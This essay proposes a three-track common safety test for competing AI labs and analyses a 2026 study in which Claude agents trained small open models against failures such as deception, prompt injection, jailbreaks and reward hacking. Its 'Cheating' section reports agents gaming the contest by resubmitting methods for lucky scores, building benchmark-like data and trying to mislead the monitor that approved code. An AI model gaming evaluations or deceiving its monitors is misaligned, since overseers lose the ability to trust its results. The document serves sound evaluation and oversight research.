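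Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws, and the maker commonly gets time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Testers could tell each lab about its own failures immediately, then send the other labs the attack once the first lab has fixed the problem or a set time has passed, whichever comes first. They should also leave out most of the failing model's answers, to make the model harder to copy.

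The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already provides a channel for some of this. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. These exchanges resemble security warnings more than LAGR's logs, since they don't come from a test that every member has taken.

The US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union ban agreements between companies that unduly restrict competition. Rival labs that publish test scores for products already on sale should face little legal risk. Exchanging launch dates or prices would be much riskier. So would agreeing not to release any model that fails a pass mark the labs set themselves, because they could choose a mark that kept a smaller rival out.

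An independent organiser reduces the danger, because the labs don't have to share their plans with one another. US law also offers some protection to joint research ventures and standards bodies. Courts judge them by whether they are reasonable overall, and those that notify the government in advance face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. In LAGR this danger hardly arose, because the customer set the pass mark.

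### Who could run the tests

Four existing organisations have some of the necessary experience.

| Organisation | Relevant experience | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, which built BLAGR and ran TrojAI's hidden tests | Works with labs through voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 | Has not put them through one common contest |
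| International network of government AI institutes | Members have run the same tests and compared results | Relies on national institutes to do the testing |
| MLCommons | Already grades chatbots against a reference system | An industry consortium whose members include AI developers |

The US Commerce Department formed CAISI from its AI Safety Institute in 2025. CAISI is the natural choice to carry on LAGR's methods, but foreign companies may not want to send their safeguards to a US agency. The UK institute has the best record of gaining access to competing labs' models. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, would be more acceptable to companies in different countries, though its members' results have not always matched.

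MLCommons comes closest to having a working contest, but it would be a poor choice for tests involving biological weapons. The prompts for those tests may themselves be dangerous, and a government body can control access to them more strictly. The organiser also needs funding that doesn't depend on the results. If labs pay for each test, the organiser has a reason to keep them happy, so a fixed levy or public funding would be better.

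### The Paris Call

In November 2026, a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which governments and companies made a promise that could support a common test. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and says that others can still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

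The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, to allow comparison, and to create a public repository that could include test tools and results. This is the text's closest equivalent to LAGR's shared logs, although working attacks would presumably count as sensitive. The declaration says the international network of institutes can help make results more comparable.

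Its promise on outside testing is weaker. According to Government.nl, developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep this promise by continuing to use evaluators it has already chosen, even if each uses different tests. Another passage commits the signatories to strict safety standards with independent evaluation, but leaves national authorities to establish or recognise the standards. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include a call for urgent results on verification, which the Canadian text omits.

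Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

Labs signed other broad pledges that autumn. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that AI companies agreed to a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a White House meeting in September. In December, Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in endorsing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Google's absence from the Paris list is therefore weak evidence that it would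 refuse a common test, especially since in August it had let outsiders test one of its models with prompts Google could not see.

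## An experiment on open models that uses most of the design

The leading labs haven't yet entered a common test like LAGR's, but a small one now exists with AI agents in place of the teams. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, working with Anthropic, published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the study mentioned earlier for its limit on computing power. Their agents competed to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

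| Part of the design | LAGR | The 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Identical robots | One open-weight model for each failure |
| Baseline | An unchanging navigation program | The same model before any agent trained it |
| Budget | Two robots a team and about a month between tests | About 30 minutes on one H200 graphics processor for each method |
| Tester | A government team | A separate evaluation program |
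| Unseen test | A new course each time | Private questions, plus a held-out benchmark |
| Score | Speed relative to the baseline | Headroom closed |
| Sharing | Complete logs for every team | A forum and leaderboard, with each method's code |

Before each contest, four agents surveyed the published methods for reducing the failure. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper that it couldn't change after seeing the score. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model and submitted it to the evaluator, which returned only overall scores.

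The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score, but they saw none of the test questions and didn't know which benchmark the researchers had held out. Unlike DARPA's courses, the questions stayed the same throughout a contest, and the evaluator typically used them to test about 150 methods.

### Why one unimproved benchmark brings the score to zero

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. If c_1 to c_k are the shares of headroom that a method closes on k benchmarks, its score is the geometric mean

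G = (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_k)^(1/k),

or zero if any c is zero or negative. The best method against sycophancy closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, and scored 26.4% overall, which implies about 8% on the third. The arithmetic mean would have been about 36%. If the third benchmark hadn't improved at all, the arithmetic mean would still have been about 34%, but the geometric mean would have been zero.

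The researchers had good reason to be this strict. When they scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the score worse. They repeated the trial with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. The winners' average change on the tests they hadn't trained for was close to zero.

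The rule also makes the score sensitive to luck. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the untrained model gets half of them right. If the errors before and after training are independent, the measured share of headroom closed has a standard error of about ten percentage points. About one time in five, a method that really closes 8% of the headroom would appear to close none of it, and its whole score would be zero.

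### A lenient capability check

A method also had to pass three tests, covering general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and following instructions (200). The evaluator disqualified a method if, on any of the three, the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's.

The check missed a consistent loss in instruction-following. Scores fell under the reported method for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them: prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. The mathematics score also fell by ten points under the method against reward hacking. All of these methods passed because a score has to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points before the two intervals separate. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

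Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. If the scores are equally uncertain, an ordinary significance test needs a gap only about 70% as large as the one at which the intervals stop overlapping, which here is 8 to 9 points. By that standard, all five of the larger falls in instruction-following were significant. Anthropic's summary of the study goes too far in describing the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

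Testers would need about 39,000 questions per model to enforce the stricter one-point limit suggested earlier, assuming scores near 50% and independent samples.

### How much the agents improved the models

The last column gives the headroom closed by the best method that passed the capability check.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
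| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
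| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each figure is typically the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is somewhat too high. If all the methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of four points, the bias would be more than ten points. The real bias is probably smaller, but the tests the agents didn't optimise for are better evidence than these figures.

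For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a new form. In the prompt injection benchmark, for example, the model acted as an agent using tools. The power-seeking and privacy tests were less independent because they came from unseen parts of benchmarks that the agents had already worked on.

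For further testing, the researchers then picked the method with the best held-out score from among the leading methods on each leaderboard. This biases that score in the chosen method's favor, though probably only modestly. With 200 questions, the highest-scoring of three equally good methods would look about three points better than it was. The ten-out-of-ten result avoids this problem because it uses the leaderboard winners.

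The chosen methods also kept their advantage over no treatment on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In four cases the larger model came from a different family, including the biggest jump, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. This is encouraging because a method's effect can depend heavily on the model. But the researchers tested only one method per failure on the larger model, so we don't know whether it would still have beaten the runner-up.

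Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, provided a test that had played no part in choosing the methods. It ran conversations of one, three and five turns and rated the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and length of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led and judged the conversations, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected both the methods and the audit.

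For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from further down the leaderboard.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboards, and the middling method against deception did about as well as the winner. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to be conclusive, but the results favour a pass mark over a ranking. A pass mark near the middle would have accepted methods almost as good as the winners, while one just above zero would have accepted a method that made the model more deceptive than it was before training.

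### Agents against human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The researchers implemented each idea, trained the target model with it three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

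The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and his co-authors don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from about 150 scores and the people from none. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the size of Claude's lead depends heavily on which results are compared. Claude closed 85% of the headroom on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but Claude's average covers only the winners of several contests, while the human average covers all six ideas. When Anthropic compares the best result from each side, Claude is only 20% ahead.

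The best human and AI methods for reducing deception were also similar. Gemma-2-2B answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but it may name Sydney if a user offers a tip for the answer they want to hear. Both methods collected the model's own answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. The agent also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, which taught the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything it read.

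The agents' main advantage was probably that they could make many attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960. A researcher working the full eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for a single idea. Neither figure includes the cost of graphics processors.

### Ten failures at once

Each main contest scored only one failure, so a method could have made another failure worse without losing points. In two longer runs, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour together, as measured by Petri. The researchers had to change the score, because the untrained models were already close to perfect on some of the ten and a plain geometric mean would have kept returning zero. If a method improved m of the ten, they took the geometric mean over those m and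 multiplied it by m/10.

Improving one kind of behaviour seldom did much harm to another, but many versions refused too many harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring version, which reached 48.0 out of 100, for this reason. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Of 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the check on refusals, so a contest without that check would have rewarded methods that make models refuse too often.

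The study then tried the same approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

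That is a striking result for so little data, but the comparison favors the agent because its 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit that guided the search. Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure also has to prevent many problems the audit didn't measure. The study didn't test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

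### Cheating

In an earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents search for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Anthropic has since learned that Claude can cheat in research by extracting test answers from a remote scoring service. In the 2026 study, the agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, much as LAGR's teams submitted code. Only the evaluator's user account could read the held-out data.

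After the contests, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data designed to resemble a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

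Most of this cheating resembles the companies' private trials on Chatbot Arena. A rule requiring the evaluator to identify repeated submissions and average their scores could largely prevent it.

The more deliberate attempts are harder to count. The monitor relied heavily on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and the same model was used to run the agents and to confirm the cheating. The researchers say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so 2.4% should be read as a minimum.

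### Whether the forum helped

LAGR's organisers believed that shared logs and code sped up progress. The 2026 study tested a similar belief for sycophancy by switching the forum off. The table shows the best score after 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a ready-made literature review | 29.4% |
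| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

The forum seems to add about six points, but each figure comes from a single run. The agents without internet access beat the ones with everything by about the same margin, though losing access is unlikely to have helped them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps. So it is still unclear whether sharing results helps.

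Another trial on sycophancy restricted what the agents' methods could include. Agents that could only train the model on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the headroom, even when they could build any data they liked. Letting them also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These are single runs too, but the gap between 6% and 26% is much harder to attribute to chance.

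### Copies of one agent

The study compares training methods under nearly equal conditions, but it can't compare labs. All five competitors in a contest were copies of Claude Opus 4.8 with the same instructions, and they tended to produce the same ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Rival labs would bring more varied methods and their own private data.

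The ten results can't be ranked against one another either. The agents closed more of the headroom on deception than on jailbreaks, but they worked on Gemma for deception and Phi for jailbreaks, because the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve for each failure. Even the three failures tested on Qwen3.5-2B used different benchmarks, so 96% for reward hacking and 26% for sycophancy don't show which problem is easier to fix.

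In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems, though they measured ability instead of safety. They gave agents from several companies the same four untrained models and seven benchmarks, and allowed ten hours on one H100 graphics processor for each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. They ran the leading agents three times to see how much the scores varied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 21.4%, too close to name a winner with confidence.

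But the agents didn't all use the same harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% with an open-source one, a far bigger gap than that between the three leading companies.

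## A test programme for competing labs in three tracks

A contest between real labs would have to compare very different safety measures from companies that have secrets to protect. The programme proposed here, which nobody has run, has three tracks. Track 1 applies every lab's safety measures to the same open-weight models. Track 2 tests each lab's own model with and without its measures, and Track 3 tests the products that customers buy. The tracks need separate results because only Track 1 can compare the measures themselves, and only Track 3 covers what the public uses.

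### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, already separates controlled from uncontrolled comparisons in MLPerf, which compares how fast computers train and run AI models. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the Closed division must use the same model as MLCommons' reference program, so a faster result reflects better hardware or software. Entrants in the Open division may replace or retrain the model. Each division has its own table of results.

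The Closed rules can be very specific. In one test, a small part of the model drafts several tokens ahead for the rest of the model to check, which saves time. MLCommons (2026) forbids entrants from retraining that part, because retraining could artificially raise the share of drafted tokens that the model accepts.

Rival entrants do much of the checking. MLCommons's 2024 submission rules required every entrant to review at least one other entry. An objection had to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they broke. If the owner's fix wasn't good enough, the review committee could ask for the entry to be moved to the Open division or withdrawn.

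Another check is the audit described in Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, in which an auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, logs in to the entrant's machine, and reruns some of the tests. The new results should normally be within 2% of the submitted ones. To find out whether the software has stored its results in advance, the auditor can ask the entrant to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that computes its answers during the test should then give bad answers at about the same speed.

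A safety audit would need a different tolerance. A failure rate of 3.2% on 1,430 prompts has a standard error of about 15% of that rate, so two honestly run tests with different prompts would seldom agree within 2%. The auditor would do better to rerun the same prompts on the same weights and compare the answers one by one.

MLCommons also restricts what entrants can say about their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* requires anyone who compares Open and Closed results to state how the Open result departs from the Closed rules. In the April 2026 round, AMD entered a text-to-video model in the Open division, which limited direct comparison with Closed results, as The Decoder pointed out. A record 24 organisations took part in that round, according to MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*. Companies will evidently accept strict rules when a good score helps to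 sell their products, though a good safety score may help sales less than a good speed score does.

Track 1 corresponds to MLPerf's Closed division, and the other two tracks correspond to its Open division. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* sets no accuracy requirement for Open entries, but all three tracks in this proposal need a limit on over-refusal.

### What each track can show

| | Track 1: shared models | Track 2: the lab's own model | Track 3: the product |
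|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Models, training budget, prompts, harness and judge | Prompts, harness and judge, plus the model within each lab | Prompts, attackers' hours and judge |
| Varies | The safety measure | The measure, and the model between labs | Everything the company controls |
| The lab hands over | Code, training data and any filter or monitor | Access to its model with each measure on and off | Nothing except permission to test |
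| Claim a good score supports | "On these models and within this budget, P leaves fewer failures than Q" | "On this lab's model, the measure removes this share of failures" | "In this week, customers' accounts gave unsafe results in this share of cases" |
| Easiest way to game it | Tune the measure to the shared models | Weaken the version without the measure | Treat suspected testers differently |

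In Track 1, the platform would be four open-weight models, from two families and in two sizes. The tester would announce three of them in advance and keep the fourth secret until the labs had locked their code. A lab that had tuned its recipe to the three known models would probably do worse on the fourth. The code would have to run unattended, as in TrojAI, because the lab couldn't adjust it for a model it had never seen.

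The tester would give every training recipe the same computing time and the same maximum number of examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models on safety data they write themselves, illustrates why. It first compared the method with rivals in their original configurations, which used training sets of different sizes. That comparison could not show whether the ranking would hold with equal training sets. When SafePath, the rival with the smallest set, was retrained on the same prompts as ThinkSafe, its average harm rate was still higher, at 11.5% against 4.5%.

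Labs also shouldn't train the shared models on answers from their own best models, because the comparison would then depend partly on which lab had the better teacher model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* imposed a similar ban. An entry that needs a private teacher could still take part in Track 2.

In Track 2, the lab would let the tester switch its filters and monitors on and off, and would supply the last version of the model from before safety training. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give government agencies similar access. If the protected model fails on 4% of prompts and the starting version fails on 20%, the measures close 80% of the headroom. With an unusually unsafe starting version that fails on 40%, they close 90%. A worse starting version raises the headroom closed but doesn't change the final failure rate, so the tester should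 always report the two together.

In **Track 3**, testers would open ordinary accounts, pay the normal price and use the product's own tools and settings. MLPerf has a similar category, "Available", for systems anyone can buy or rent. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* likewise limits its leaderboard to models generally available to the public.

Companies often ban accounts that make dangerous requests, and the test should count this as a safety measure. Suppose a product fails on 2% of independent attempts. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success, but a ban after ten attempts cuts that to 18%. A tester who opened a new account for every prompt would miss this protection. The company would have to agree not to take legal action over the tests, but it shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers. Repeating some prompts at the start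 and end of the week would help show whether the product had changed.

### One round with six labs

Suppose six labs enter Track 1. Training depends partly on chance, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, and a number called a seed fixes those choices. If each lab trains each of the four models with three seeds, there are 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 trained models. Giving each the 1,430 prompts from the earlier sample-size calculation produces 102,960 answers.

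The tester would also run the four untreated models and 12 control models trained for the same length of time on ordinary material. The controls show how much of a change comes from retraining alone. These 16 models add 22,880 answers. To check for over-refusal, the tester would give each of the 88 models 1,140 harmless requests, enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 2% from one of 4%. This adds 100,320 answers. The judges would grade about 226,000 answers in total.

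The cost depends mainly on the training budget. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an H200 graphics processor at $5.97 an hour in several regions, with rates due for revision in October 2026. At that price, 72 half-hour runs like those in the automated-researcher study would cost about $215. The estimate below allows much more computing time so that labs can enter slower methods such as reinforcement learning. It gives each run eight H200s, for three hours on a small model or a day on a large one.

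Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, the judge, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written for bulk requests. Grading an answer costs 0.3 cents if the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300. The estimate includes a second judge from another developer, at the same price, because Anthropic might be one of the entrants. It values people's time at $150 an hour, the rate paid to the human researchers in the automated-researcher study.

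| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training 72 models | 7,776 processor-hours | $46,400 |
| Training 12 controls | 1,296 processor-hours | $7,700 |
| Running all 88 models | One processor-hour for a small model, eight for a large one | $2,400 |
| Grading 226,000 answers | Two AI judges | $1,400 |
| Writing the prompts | 30 minutes for a harmful request, 10 for a harmless one | $135,800 |
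| Checking 2% of the grades | Two minutes each | $22,700 |
| Running the labs' code | Two engineers for three months | $144,000 |
| Total | | $360,400 |

People account for more than four-fifths of the $360,000 cost. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, but using it for both judges would save only about $1,300. That saving isn't worth the risk that a weaker judge would miss serious failures.

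Track 2 can reuse the prompts. Testing six labs' models, each in four configurations, would produce about 62,000 answers. If each prompt took 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, this would cost around $2,700 even at the prices for Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Long agent tasks would cost far more. In Track 3, 200 hours of skilled attack on each of six products would add $180,000. The whole round would then cost roughly $540,000, and four rounds a year would cost about $2.2 million. Scientific American's figures suggest that DARPA paid about that much to a single LAGR team. The estimate excludes the cost of the labs' own staff, who would have to package their methods.

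The number of seeds may limit precision more than the number of prompts does. Suppose the same recipe's failure rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds. The average of three seeds then has a standard error of 0.58 points, and the difference between two labs on one model has a standard error of 0.82 points. More prompts wouldn't reduce either figure. Averaging the difference over all four models would halve its standard error to 0.41 points, if the seeds' effects are independent.

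Six labs also make 15 pairs, but 1,430 prompts are enough for only one planned comparison. Comparing all 15 pairs while keeping the overall risk of finding a false difference at 5% would take about 2,600 prompts. Comparing each lab only with the baseline, against a pass mark, requires six comparisons and avoids most of that increase.

### A winner that adds little to its own lab's model

Suppose lab C's measure wins Track 1. It cuts the average failure rate on the shared models from 30% to 6%, closing 80% of the headroom, while the runner-up closes 70%. In Track 2, lab C's own model fails on 29 of the 1,430 prompts without the measure and on 24 with it. The measure seems to close 17% of the headroom there, but a difference of five failures could easily be luck.

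Lab C's model may have had little left to fix, which would explain a smaller absolute reduction but not why the relative reduction fell from 80% to 17%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot. The median rate of safety violations was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones. A measure that halved violations would remove 36 percentage points from the typical open-weight model and only 12 from the typical proprietary one, a 50% relative reduction in both cases.

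That fall has at least two possible explanations. Lab C's other safeguards may already stop the failures that the measure would have prevented, or the measure may not work on lab C's model at all. The tester can distinguish these by switching off all the safeguards and then turning on only the new measure. The table shows invented results for each case.

| Lab C's own model | Other safeguards overlap | Measure doesn't transfer |
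|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 25% | 25% |
| The new measure alone | 5% | 22% |
| The other safeguards alone | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Everything | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The usual Track 2 comparison covers only the last two rows, which are the same in both cases. If the other safeguards overlap with the measure, the measure still works well as a backup. Someone who got past lab C's filters would face a model that fails on 5% of prompts instead of 25%. A lab with weaker safeguards would have good reason to adopt the measure. If the measure doesn't transfer, lab C gains almost nothing from it, though it may still help developers who build on open-weight models like those in Track 1.

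The overlap also means that no single number describes the measure's contribution. The measure removes 20 percentage points if the lab adds it first and 0.3 if the lab adds it last. Averaging the two is a reasonable compromise and gives 10.15 points for the new measure. The same calculation gives 13.15 for the other safeguards, and the two averages add up to the full fall of 23.3 points. Publishing all four rows would be better.

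The prompts may also be too easy for lab C's model. Reliably distinguishing failure rates of 2.0% and 1.7% would take nearly 32,000 independent prompts on each side, so testing whether the measure helps would take fewer prompts if they were harder. If skilled attackers can make the protected model fail 20% of the time, a useful measure could lower that rate by a larger, more easily detected amount.

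### Rules for a round

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks before the start | Labs register their measures and name the exact scores they will accept as results |
| Start | Labs lock their code and models, and the tester then draws the seeds and names the fourth shared model |
| Weeks 1–3 | The tester runs Track 1 on its own computers |
| Week 4 | The tester runs Tracks 2 and 3 |
| Weeks 5–6 | Labs check their results and file objections |
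| Week 7 | The tester publishes every entry and retires the prompts |

The order keeps the prompts off the labs' servers for as long as possible. The eight weeks' notice is copied from MLPerf, which also releases the random seeds for its speed tests only a week before entries are due.

Registration stops a lab or a tester from choosing the main result after seeing the scores. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, registered the prediction that models with more intensive safety training would show a larger gap on one of its measures. Across five models the rank correlation was only 0.10, so the paper reported no support for the prediction. A threshold pattern fitted the data better, but readers could see from the registration that this explanation came afterwards. With so few models, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. A contest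 between six labs would be similarly weak evidence for general claims, for example that labs with larger safety teams have better safeguards.

The limits on side effects would be the ones suggested earlier, 2% over-refusal and one percentage point of lost capability. The automated-researcher study shows how much the over-refusal limit matters. In two trials that scored agents on a single jailbreak benchmark, methods that exceeded the limit closed 80% and 95% of the headroom, while those that stayed within it closed 29% and 43%. Some of the rejected methods produced models that answered as few as 6% of harmless requests.

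The burden of proof should fall on the lab. To be 95% confident that a measure's true over-refusal rate is below 2%, the tester could allow at most 14 wrong refusals in 1,140 requests. A measure with a true rate of 1% would pass about four times in five. The tester should choose requests that all the untreated models answer, so that refusals a model would have made anyway don't count against the measure.

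For general ability, the strict limit becomes practical to test if the treated and untreated models answer the same questions. If training flips 10% of answers between right and wrong, detecting a one-point loss takes about 7,800 questions instead of the 39,000 needed with separate samples. MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has 14,042 questions, which is enough for the shared-question comparison. The tester would also need to check for nonsense answers, since a judge may rate them as harmless. In its longer runs, the automated-researcher study counted an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than three words or if fewer than 40% of its words were distinct.

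**Publication.** MLPerf's 2024 rules let entrants withdraw some or all of their results a week before publication, after they had seen everyone else's. A safety contest shouldn't copy this, because labs with poor scores would have a reason to withdraw. A lab could withdraw before the tester ran its entry, but after that the result would stand, even if it was worse than the baseline. If an objection showed that the tester had made a mistake, it would publish the correction in a change log, as MLCommons does.

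The tester would report each result with the details OpenAI recommends for outside evaluations, including the exact system, harness, budget and checks for faulty tasks. It would also publish retired prompts after the labs had had time to fix the problems those prompts exposed, except for any that could help someone cause serious harm.

To replace a baseline, the tester would announce the new one a round before its first use, then run it beside the old one for three rounds. If the new baseline had 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44 times as many failures as the old one in those rounds, the tester could convert later scores with the geometric mean, about 0.40. Ratios of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 have the same mean but vary too much to use for conversion. A simple rule would be to start a new series of scores if the largest ratio is more than 1.5 times the smallest. MLCommons similarly decides which versions of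 an MLPerf test are compatible and bars comparisons between incompatible ones.

The four shared models will also become outdated. The tester should replace only one at a time, so that consecutive rounds have three models in common.

### Small models may lack the dangerous behaviour

A small model can't carry out a long, subtle sabotage plan, so it can't be used to test a measure that prevents sabotage. It may also fail a safety test because it misunderstood the task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against both problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used a model to study a failure only if its safety score before training was between 5% and 90% on every benchmark for that failure. They also read about 25 of the model's answers on each benchmark to check that the failures were real. Track 1 should apply the same rules and leave out any behaviour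 that the shared models don't show.

Larger open-weight models would let the contest include more of these behaviours. AMD (2026) reports MLPerf results from September on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so competing companies can run a contest on a shared model of that size. Retraining such a model 18 times, with three seeds for each of six labs, would cost much more than running it.

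The tester could instead train a dangerous behaviour into a smaller model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for AuditBench. That would give the tester something to measure, but an implanted behaviour may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises naturally. For the most serious dangers, Track 1 can therefore screen out methods that fail on simple cases, but it can't show that the rest would work on a leading model.

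### Labs may submit their second-best methods

A lab has little reason to give a tester its most valuable training method, particularly if rivals will later see the code. MLPerf publishes entrants' code after each round, but a safety contest would probably have to be less open. The tester could publish a description of each method immediately and the code a year later, though outsiders would have to wait until then to repeat the experiment.

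MLPerf's three categories could help customers tell whether a winning method protects a real product. An "Available" system is already on sale. A "Preview" system must normally be on sale by the next round and perform at least as well as it did in the contest, or MLCommons marks the earlier result as invalid. Everything else counts as research. Labs in Track 1 could use the same labels for their safety measures, and the tester could check an "Available" label by running the submitted measure on the lab's own model in Track 2.

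Some labs would still hold back their best work, so their Track 1 scores would reflect only the methods they are willing to share. Those scores would be useful to other developers but may underrate the labs.

### Measures built into pre-training cannot move to another model

This objection is largely right, and the automated-researcher study tested only methods used later in training. In Track 1, a lab that filters dangerous biology out of its pre-training data should be listed as "not entered" for that measure rather than given a zero.

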